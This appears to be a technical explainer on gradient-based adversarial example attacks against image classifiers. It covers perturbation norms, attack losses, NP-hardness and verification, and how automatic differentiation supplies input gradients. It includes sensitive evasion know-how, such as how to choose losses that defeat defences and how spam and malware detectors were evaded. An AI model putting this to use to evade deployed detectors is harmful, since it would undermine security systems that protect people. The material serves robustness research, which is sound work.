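# Finding Adversarial Examples with Gradients: Optimisation Methods and Automatic Differentiation

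## What an adversarial example is and how they were first found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The usual example is a photograph altered so little that a person sees no difference, although an image classifier labels the original correctly and the altered copy as something unrelated. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, calls making such inputs an evasion attack. The attacker changes only the input to the trained model, whereas in a poisoning attack they tamper with the training data or the model itself.

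The weakness has been public for more than a decade, and nobody has fixed it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision. One ordinary network in their study correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, but its accuracy falls to 0% under attack.

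Attackers search for these inputs, usually by following a gradient that software computes automatically. How well the search works is a separate question from who can run it. The evidence on both questions comes from mathematical theory, controlled comparisons, case reports of failed defences, tests on deployed systems, surveys and trials with AI agents.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 values between 0 and 1, and a colour picture has three values per pixel. The model runs the list through a long formula with adjustable constants, called weights, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the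 exponentials. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so the answer is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how badly the model does on an image. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

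The gradient of a function is the list of its derivatives, one for each quantity that can vary. Each derivative is the rate at which the function changes as that quantity increases. Treated as a vector, the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step of a given length raises the function most in that direction and lowers it most in the opposite direction.

Training and attacking use the same loss L and differ in what moves. Write x for the input, y for its true label, θ for the weights and η for a small step size:

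Training: θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(x, y; θ)

Attack: x ← x + η ∇x L(x, y; θ)

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed image, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The derivatives in the second line, one per pixel value, form the input gradient. Anyone who can train a network therefore already has most of what they need to attack one.

Misclassification is a yes-or-no outcome, so it gives the attacker no useful gradient. The attacker instead maximises a differentiable substitute, called the attack loss. This does not have to be the training loss, and can be, for example, cross-entropy or the negative of the margin.

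### The size of a change and the attacker's access

The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, written δ. Without a limit on the size of δ, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the whole image with a different one. This limit is called the budget, written ε, and it depends on a norm, which is a rule for measuring size.

A patch of four pixels is enough to illustrate the four norms in common use. Suppose the pixel values are 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, and a toy linear classifier has a margin of 0.3 on the patch, with derivatives of +1, −1, +1 and −1 with respect to the four pixels. Lowering the first and third pixels by 0.1 and raising the other two by 0.1 reduces the margin from 0.3 to −0.1, so the classifier errs. Lowering only the first pixel by 0.4 reduces the margin by the same amount. Which perturbation is smaller depends on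 the norm.

| Norm | What it measures | Four pixels changed by 0.1 | One pixel changed by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 4 | 1 |

The choice of norm affects how an attack changes the look of a real image. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks as a faint blur over the whole image and ℓ1 attacks as scattered, strongly altered pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise. For CIFAR-10, the most common setting is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to about 3% of its range.

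Once a norm and a budget are fixed, robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where those failed.

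Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to send queries and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the black-box setting more practical and justify white-box tests as a check against the worst case. Without the weights, an attacker can't compute the target's gradient, but can train or download a surrogate model and use its gradients instead.

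### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on evading classifiers began before the work on photographs. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a filter while leaving the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after. The filters were linear, with one fixed weight per word, so finding the right edits took little searching. The spammer disguised the words weighted most heavily towards spam, or added words typical of legitimate mail.

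Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it. Against the nonlinear version, the most aggressive strategy they could think of worked on 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this to the complicated transformation inside the classifier, which seemed hard to invert. Biggio and Roli consider that inference mistaken, because the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence that a better-aimed attack would also fail. In a nonlinear classifier, the importance of each feature changes from one input to the next, and the gradient at a given input shows which features matter there and in which direction.

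In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) turned this observation into an algorithm. They used gradient descent on a malicious sample to lower the classifier's score for "malicious", while keeping the sample within a set distance of the original. They worked out the gradients by hand for each type of classifier and tested the attack mainly on PDF malware. They also included a small demonstration on handwritten digits, using a linear classifier that distinguished "3" from "7". The attack could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, or about six levels out of 255 per pixel if spread evenly. The classifier classified the altered "3" as a "7", although it only weakly resembled one.

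### The experiment of December 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues independently arrived at a gradient-based search in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned and had no attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting the background or the object's shape to change visibly, but the changes they found were almost invisible. The name "adversarial examples" comes from their paper.

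Their main measurements used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. For each image, they chose a wrong class and searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make the network predict that class, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. This problem can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses gradients. They reported the perturbation's size as distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel. A distortion of 0.06 means that a typical pixel changed by about 6% of the range from black to white.

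They did this for six networks. Three were linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Two others had two hidden layers each, and the last was built on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. For comparison, they also fed the networks images with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.3.

| Network | Error on unaltered training images | Average distortion that brings accuracy to 0% | Error with noise of 0.1 | Error with noise of 0.3 |
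|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

For three of the six networks, an average distortion of about 0.06 caused every distorted image to be misclassified. Noise of 0.3, roughly five times as large, left at least 84% of the images correctly classified on each of those three. These error rates overstate the effect of the noise, because the linear networks already misclassified many clean images. The error rate of the one with extreme weight decay rose from 21.2% on clean images to 22.7% with noise. Noise of 0.1 did not clearly reduce accuracy on any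 of the six. Szegedy and colleagues also show digits under noise of 1.0, which a person can hardly read, and accuracy on those was still 51%.

The networks were small and the comparison in the table uses training images, so the exact figures should not be given much weight. The search was approximate, but that does not undermine the result. If L-BFGS missed a smaller perturbation, the true gap between searched and random changes is wider than the table shows.

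Szegedy and colleagues found the same effect in photographs. They altered pictures that AlexNet, then a leading network for classifying photographs, had classified correctly, so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, about a tenth of what the digits needed. They report that the search succeeded for every network and sample they tried. Some of the altered digits also transferred, causing errors in networks other than the one used to compute them.

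### Why chance rarely finds them

A model can thus do well on both clean and noisy images and still have an error very close to nearly every input. Ordinary testing seldom reveals these errors. Modern networks show the same pattern. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, had 94.85% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. A 20-step gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. When they instead added uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, the network kept 97.64% of its correct answers, and with noise four times as large it kept 47.07%.

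Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" of very low probability, scattered densely through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals. They said they did not deeply understand how often these pockets occur, and later work suggests a simpler geometry.

For a linear classifier with d inputs, the shortest perturbation that causes an error moves the image directly against the gradient of the margin, towards the decision boundary, the surface on which the margin is zero. A random perturbation typically has only about 1/√d of its length along that direction. The rest runs parallel to the boundary and brings the image no closer to it. A random perturbation must therefore be about √d times as long as the shortest one to cause an error. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a bound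 of this form for linear classifiers and uniform noise, and connected it to the gap that Szegedy's group had measured.

For MNIST, the factor is √784, or 28. A network that fails at a distortion of 0.06 found by search should therefore tolerate noise until the noise's standard deviation reaches the order of 1. This roughly matches the 2013 experiment, where accuracy had fallen to half at about that level. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the factor is about 400.

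Neural networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the same √d relation holds for a nonlinear classifier so long as its decision boundary is nearly flat near the image. On this view, an adversarial example lies across a long, nearly flat stretch of boundary close to the image, rather than in a hidden pocket. A step in a random direction runs mostly parallel to that boundary.

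To test the theory on real networks, they restricted the search to m randomly chosen directions out of d. The theory predicts that the smallest successful perturbation will then be √(d/m) times as large as the unrestricted one. They tested four networks on 1,000 images each, reducing m to as little as d/100, and the average measured size stayed within 10% of the prediction throughout. For pure noise, which is a single random direction, they give only theoretical figures and example images, so the prediction has less support there.

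The intermediate cases matter more to an attacker. If the attacker can use only 1% of the directions, chosen at random, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times the minimum size, which may still be too faint to see on a large photograph. An attacker can therefore lose most of the freedom to change the image and still succeed, provided that they search the remaining directions properly.

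## The search written as a constrained optimisation problem

An attacker wants the model to be wrong and the perturbation to be small. These aims conflict because a larger perturbation usually allows a more confident error. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats every gradient-based attack as a trade-off between the two. In practice, an attack turns one aim into a constraint and optimises the other, which gives two standard problems.

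### Two versions of the problem

The fixed-budget problem limits the size of the perturbation and looks for the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here L is the attack loss. The minimum-norm problem insists on an error and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes one:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ, and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

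The last condition in each problem keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is still an image. Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker can tighten these limits for individual pixels. Setting both limits of a pixel to its original value freezes it, which is useful when the attacker can alter an object but not its background. Neither problem restricts colour values to the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search over continuous values and then round them. If rounding spoils the result, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

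The minimum-norm problem yields more information per image than the fixed-budget problem. Its solution gives the distance d from the image to the nearest error, so an attack fails at every budget below d and can succeed at any budget of d or more. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images with d greater than ε. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07, where 0 marks an image that the model already gets wrong. Robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 0, 60% at 0.01, 40% at 0.03 and 0% at 0.07. One exact solution per image therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget, whereas the fixed-budget problem must be solved again for each ε.

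*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the whole curve of robustness against the budget ε, because the curves of two models can cross. One model may be more robust at small budgets and less robust at large ones, so a ranking at a single ε depends on which ε the evaluator chose.

### Targeted and untargeted goals

Both problems above describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks a particular wrong class t, as Szegedy's group did in 2013. In the minimum-norm problem, the constraint becomes that the model classifies x + δ as t. In the fixed-budget problem, the attacker maximises a loss that rises with the score of class t.

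Untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones because they can end in whichever wrong class is nearest. Carlini and Wagner measured the difference on 1,000 MNIST digits with a minimum-ℓ2-norm attack. Reaching the easiest wrong class took a perturbation of average length 1.94, compared with 3.47 for a randomly chosen wrong class and 6.03 for the hardest.

An attacker can also solve the untargeted problem by running a targeted attack on each wrong class and keeping the best result. With K classes this takes K − 1 runs instead of one, but Carlini and Wagner consider it more accurate. The target only steers the search, and Scionis and colleagues note that misclassification into another wrong class along the way still counts as a success.

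### A substitute for the yes-or-no outcome

Misclassification is a step function of δ, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it is undefined. The attacker therefore cannot use this gradient to guide the search.

People who train models face the same difficulty, so they minimise a smooth upper bound on the error. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is sound for training but not for attacking. Minimising the bound also limits the error, but maximising it need not raise the error at all. Choosing an attack loss therefore takes more care than choosing a training loss.

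Write z for the logits, p for the softmax probabilities and y for the true class. Most attacks use one of these losses:

Cross-entropy: CE = −ln p_y

Logit difference: LD = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

Difference-of-logits ratio: DLR = (max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

In the last formula, z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The logit difference is the negative of the margin.

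**Cross-entropy** is the usual default, since the training code already contains it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give its gradient, which rearranges to:

∇x CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇x(z_i − z_y)

Each term raises one wrong class relative to the true class, weighted by the wrong class's probability. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so they are all close to zero when the model is confident in the true class. The table below shows this effect for an image in a three-class problem where the first class is correct. Each row is a version of the same classifier with its logits scaled differently, so all three versions make identical decisions.

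| Logits | Total weight in the cross-entropy gradient (1 − p_y) | Logit difference | Difference-of-logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.53 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 10, 6, 2 | 0.018 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 100, 60, 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −40 | −0.5 |

A small gradient is harmful only because of rounding. Without rounding, the attacker could compensate by taking larger steps or, as many ℓ∞ attacks do, by using only the sign of each derivative. But a 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so in the last row the computer stores p_y as exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that lowers the true class's score becomes zero. Once the margin is a little over 100, the other parts round to zero as well, leaving the search with no direction. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the relative error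 that grows as the gradient shrinks. The assumed precision is 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers but only 2⁻¹⁰ for 16-bit ones, so rounding becomes a problem sooner in lower-precision arithmetic.

Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. When they ran a 100-step attack with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack achieved little. They then divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which leaves every decision unchanged, and robust accuracy under the same attack was much lower.

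Targeted attacks largely avoid this problem. When an attacker minimises −ln p_t, the gradient has a total weight of 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 while the model is still confident in the true class and becomes small only after the attack has succeeded.

Cross-entropy has a second defect, which exact arithmetic would not fix. In a ten-class version of an example by Robey and colleagues, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.11 at one candidate point, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. At another point, it gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. Only the second point is an adversarial example, but its cross-entropy is 0.71, against 2.21 for the first. An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly would therefore choose the first point and miss the adversarial example.

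**The logit difference** avoids both defects. Its gradient is not weighted by a probability, and its value is positive only when the model errs. Robey and colleagues prove that maximising it over all wrong classes and all perturbations within the budget is equivalent to solving the original problem. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it gives an adversarial example; otherwise, none exists within the budget. The guarantee requires the true maximum, which a gradient search may not reach.

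Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks on MNIST. With random targets, the logit difference and cross-entropy both succeeded on every image, with average perturbations of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Three objectives based directly on probabilities, without a logarithm, succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the images. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but judging by these figures it seems mediocre rather than worst.

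The logit difference considers only one rival class at a time, and Yu and colleagues suspect that ignoring the other logits weakens the attack. It also scales with the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle still cause numerical errors.

Croce and Hein proposed the **difference-of-logits ratio** to solve the scale problem. Dividing one gap between logits by another cancels the scale, which is why the last column of the table is constant. The ratio needs at least three classes and is undefined when the top three logits are equal, a case where *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets the loss to zero. It also fails for a target that ranks third, because the numerator and denominator cancel and the loss stays at −1. For targeted attacks, Croce and Hein therefore replace the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth.

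They also compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, using the same search method throughout. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit difference and 48.5% with the ratio, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last two averages are close, but on individual models the logit difference did up to 21% worse than the ratio and at most 5% better. For ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

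Yu and colleagues instead repair cross-entropy by dividing all the logits by the current gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant, and multiplying by a chosen factor. The gap passed to the softmax is then always moderate, and every class still contributes to the gradient. They report stronger attacks than with any of the three standard losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### How hard the exact problem is

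A good loss gives the search a direction, but it doesn't guarantee that the search finds the best perturbation. It would if the problem were convex, meaning roughly that it had no local optimum in which a search could get stuck. The constraints are convex for the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, but the network isn't, so there is no such guarantee.

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive value unchanged (on) and replace a negative one with zero (off). Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and standard software can quickly search the inputs that produce that pattern. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had only 300 units, which still allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns,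 or about 10⁹⁰.

Katz's group proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but a method that always finds an answer quickly probably doesn't exist, because it would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

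Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make each variable true (1) or false (0) so that every clause holds. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, where 1 − c stands for "not c", the network computes:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when every clause holds, so finding an input that produces n solves the puzzle. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

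Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget is a special case of this question, but it is no easier. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check.

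*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that proving a property for all inputs remains coNP-complete even for networks only four units wide. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines whether the hard cases depend on finely tuned weights that would never occur in practice. It shows that, under a standard assumption, no exact method is fast on average for every starting network, even after random noise is added to every weight. The ReLUs seem to cause the difficulty, since *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) notes that the standard verification problems are all solvable in polynomial time for networks of purely linear units.

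A defender who trains a model has an even harder problem, because they must find weights for which no perturbation works. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem belongs to a class believed to be strictly harder than NP, even when the model has to be robust on only one input. They suggest this is one reason attackers keep breaking new defences.

These are all worst-case results about networks that somebody could construct, and trained networks may be far easier to search. Marro and Lombardi tested this on about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used networks small enough, at roughly 2,000 to 80,000 weights, for an exact solver to find the true minimum distance. They also ran seven approximate methods, one of which just added random noise, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. On average it was 4.09% larger than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.21% larger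 on CIFAR-10. Settings that needed less computation, taking about eight hours on a single desktop computer, did about as well.

So gradient searches can come very close to the optimum despite the hardness results. But the comparison leaves out the cases that the solver failed to settle, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and these may be the hardest. For large networks, computing exact answers is infeasible, so nobody can measure the gap this way.

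### What success and failure prove

An attacker can prove that an attack succeeded by showing the perturbed image that the model gets wrong. If an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of a model's error on new data, whereas error under a particular attack is a biased estimate that can only understate the worst-case error. They call this gap the model's obscurity to that attack, and it can be large. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, had 75% accuracy in its original evaluation and less than 10% under their stronger attack.

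Formal verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by counting the images for which a verifier can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer. If the verifier finds no proof, the image may still be safe. Suppose that attacks succeed on 40 out of 100 images and a verifier proves 35 others safe. True robust accuracy then lies between 35% and 60%, because the remaining 25 images are undecided. Similarly, an attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, and a verifier gives a lower bound.

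A claim that a counterexample exists is also easier for outsiders to check than a claim that none exists. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes how entrants in this annual competition for verification software report counterexamples in a standard format, which the organisers can check by running the network. The organisers counted 437 results from one tool as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. A result that no counterexample exists usually comes with nothing comparable to check, and requiring tools to produce a proof is still a longer-term goal.

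### Whether a norm measures the right thing

The discussion so far has used a norm to measure how much an image has changed. Carlini and Wagner use norms throughout but concede that none perfectly matches human perception. For example, shifting a fine black-and-white checkerboard by one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount, but a viewer sees the same pattern. Conversely, adding a few dark pixels to a handwritten 3 can turn it into an 8, which is a small change in the ℓ0 norm but alters the correct answer.

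Minimising a norm may also not match what attackers want. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as small as possible. They trace it to the 2013 experiment, which was not a security test. An attacker who is free to make larger changes would prefer a confident error to a minimal perturbation. A malware author doesn't care how similar the altered file looks to the original, so long as the program still works. Some attacks ignore similarity altogether. Researchers have hidden voice commands in audio that a phone recognises as speech but a person does not. Carlini and Wagner note that these are not strictly adversarial examples, because they don't resemble any original input.

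The main defence of norms is that they let software test any number of candidates without a person looking at each one. Uesato and colleagues choose ε small enough that the correct label can't change anywhere within the budget, so the original label applies to every candidate. Marro and Lombardi likewise call the norm-based definition a simplification that is adequate when ε is small enough.

This reply supports conclusions from failed tests better than conclusions from passed ones. If an invisible change makes a model err, the model has a fault, even if real attackers would use other methods. But a model that withstands all such changes may still fail under a shift, a rotation or different lighting. Scionis and colleagues also warn that resistance to faint changes across a whole image may not extend to strong changes in a few pixels.

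The objection therefore applies more to particular constraints than to the optimisation approach, which can use others. Where necessary, Biggio and Roli replace the norm with the set of changes the application allows. Some malware detectors, for example, count the instructions in a file. An attacker can safely add instructions that never run but can't remove working ones, so the constraint is that no count may fall. The attacker can follow the gradient within that limit as they would within a norm budget.

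## How automatic differentiation computes the gradient of an input

The search requires the input gradient, whichever loss and constraint the attacker chooses. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues derived this gradient by hand, with a separate formula for each type of classifier they attacked.

A linear classifier gives an input the score g(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature. The gradient is simply w, the same at every input. A support vector machine instead compares the input with stored training examples x_i, using a similarity function called a kernel, and adds up the similarities with weights c_i. With the kernel exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), where γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance, the gradient is:

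∇g(x) = −2γ Σ_i c_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²)(x − x_i)

Each term points towards or away from one stored example, and distant examples hardly count. A second kernel needed a second formula. For a neural network with one hidden layer of S-shaped (sigmoid) units and an output g between 0 and 1, they derived:

∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) Σ_k w_k δ_k(1 − δ_k) v_ki

Here v_ki is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, δ_k is that unit's output, and w_k is the weight from the unit to the final score. A second hidden layer would add another sum inside this one. The group also added a term to the attack loss that draws the altered sample towards regions full of legitimate samples, which needed its own formulas. The method works for any classifier with a differentiable score, but each new classifier or loss needs a new derivation and new code.

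### Rules applied to numbers

*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) lists three alternatives to deriving gradients by hand. Numerical differentiation changes one input slightly, runs the program again and divides the change in output by the change in input. Symbolic differentiation, used in computer algebra systems, turns a formula into the formula for its derivative. It requires the whole model as a closed formula, and the result can be enormous. For example, applying the rule l → 4l(1 − l) three times to a starting value x gives a compact product, but the unsimplified derivative is a sum of four long products.

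Automatic differentiation applies the same rules of calculus to numbers. In this example, the program keeps the current value l and its derivative d, which starts at 1. Each step replaces d with 4(1 − 2l)d and then l with 4l(1 − l). From x = 0.2, three steps give a derivative of 9.066, exact up to rounding, without building the long formula. The method also works for programs with loops and branches, because each run is a list of elementary operations.

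Carrying derivatives along with the calculation in this way is called forward mode. It works well for a function of one variable, but each run gives the derivatives with respect to only one input, so an attacker would have to repeat it for every pixel value.

### The backward pass on a small network

Reverse mode computes all the derivatives of one output in two passes. On the forward pass, the program runs as usual while the software records each operation and the values it will need later. On the backward pass, the software starts at the loss and works back through the record, finding the derivative of the loss with respect to each intermediate quantity. At each operation, it multiplies the derivative it already has by the operation's derivative. When a quantity feeds into several later operations, the software adds their contributions.

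A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show this:

a₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(a₁)

a₂ = 3x₂ − x₁, h₂ = ReLU(a₂)

z = h₁ − h₂, L = ln(1 + e^(−z))

The outputs h₁ and h₂ are the logits of two classes. The first class is correct, so z is the margin and L is the cross-entropy loss. For the input x = (0.6, 0.4), the forward pass fills in the second column of the table from the bottom up, and the backward pass fills in the third from the top down.

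| Quantity | Value | Derivative of L with respect to it | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.598 | 1 | starting value |
| z | 0.2 | −0.45 | −1/(1 + e^z) |
| h₁ | 0.8 | −0.45 | 1 × (−0.45) |
| h₂ | 0.6 | 0.45 | −1 × (−0.45) |
| a₁ | 0.8 | −0.45 | ReLU is on, so slope 1 |
| a₂ | 0.6 | 0.45 | ReLU is on, so slope 1 |
| x₁ | 0.6 | −1.35 | 2 × (−0.45) + (−1) × 0.45 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 1.80 | −1 × (−0.45) + 3 × 0.45 |

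The input gradient of the loss is therefore about (−1.35, 1.80). If the backward pass starts from z instead of L, the same steps give the gradient of the margin, (3, −4). The loss gradient is this vector multiplied by −0.45, so the loss rises when x₁ falls and x₂ rises. As a check, increasing x₁ from 0.6 to 0.61 lowers the loss from 0.5981 to 0.5847, a slope of −1.34, which is close to the computed −1.35.

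The backward pass can also compute the derivatives for the weights, which are needed for training. For example, the weight of 2 between x₁ and a₁ has the derivative −0.45 × 0.6 = −0.27.

Switching from training a model to attacking it requires changing some settings in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Autograd mechanics*, a flag named requires_grad marks the quantities to differentiate. It is on by default for weights and off for ordinary data, so an attacker turns it on for the image and can turn it off for the weights. The attacker should also put the model into evaluation mode, because some layers, such as dropout, switch off random units during training, and the gradient would otherwise be for a randomly altered network.

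### What a gradient costs

According to Baydin and colleagues, computing all the derivatives of a function with n inputs and m outputs takes the equivalent of n × c function evaluations in forward mode and m × c in reverse mode, where c is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. An attack loss is a single number, so m is 1 and reverse mode takes the equivalent of c function evaluations, regardless of the number of pixels.

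*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains why computing the gradient takes a fixed multiple of the forward pass's computation, however many inputs there are. Each elementary operation has only a few arguments, and its derivatives are easy to compute from values that the forward pass has already produced. The backward pass handles each link between an operation and an argument once, with a small, fixed amount of work.

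One example is the product of n numbers. For 784 numbers, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, the product takes 783 multiplications. Each derivative is the product of the other 783 numbers, so computing all 784 derivatives separately takes 613,088 multiplications. Reverse mode does two multiplications on the backward pass for each one on the forward pass, so it computes the product and all its derivatives in 2,349 multiplications, three times as many as the product alone takes.

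Published constants differ because researchers count different operations. In *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) quote a bound of 5 from a 1983 theorem by Baur and Strassen. Gasnikov and colleagues give the constant in the same theorem as 3, but they don't count additions and multiplications by constants. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, since the computation required by the alternative grows with the number of pixels.

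A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. To compute one gradient, numerical differentiation runs the network once on the original image and once more with each value changed in turn, which makes 150,529 runs. An attack of 20 steps would need about three million runs, whereas reverse mode needs computation equivalent to about 60.

Numerical differentiation is also less accurate. A large step measures the slope over too wide an interval, while a small step subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses digits to rounding. Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations*, call this the stepsize dilemma. In the small network above, the loss is near 0.6, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. With a step of 10⁻⁷, the estimated slope can only be a multiple of about 0.6, and the closest multiple to the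 true value of −1.35 is −1.19.

Baydin and colleagues timed the three methods on a physics formula with up to 50 variables, the Helmholtz free energy of a mixed fluid. The table gives the time to compute one gradient as a multiple of the time to evaluate the formula once.

| Number of variables | Numerical differentiation | Forward mode | Reverse mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.52 |
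| 8 | 6.93 | 2.66 | 2.16 |
| 22 | 17.15 | 4.54 | 2.31 |
| 50 | 28.63 | 7.69 | 1.96 |

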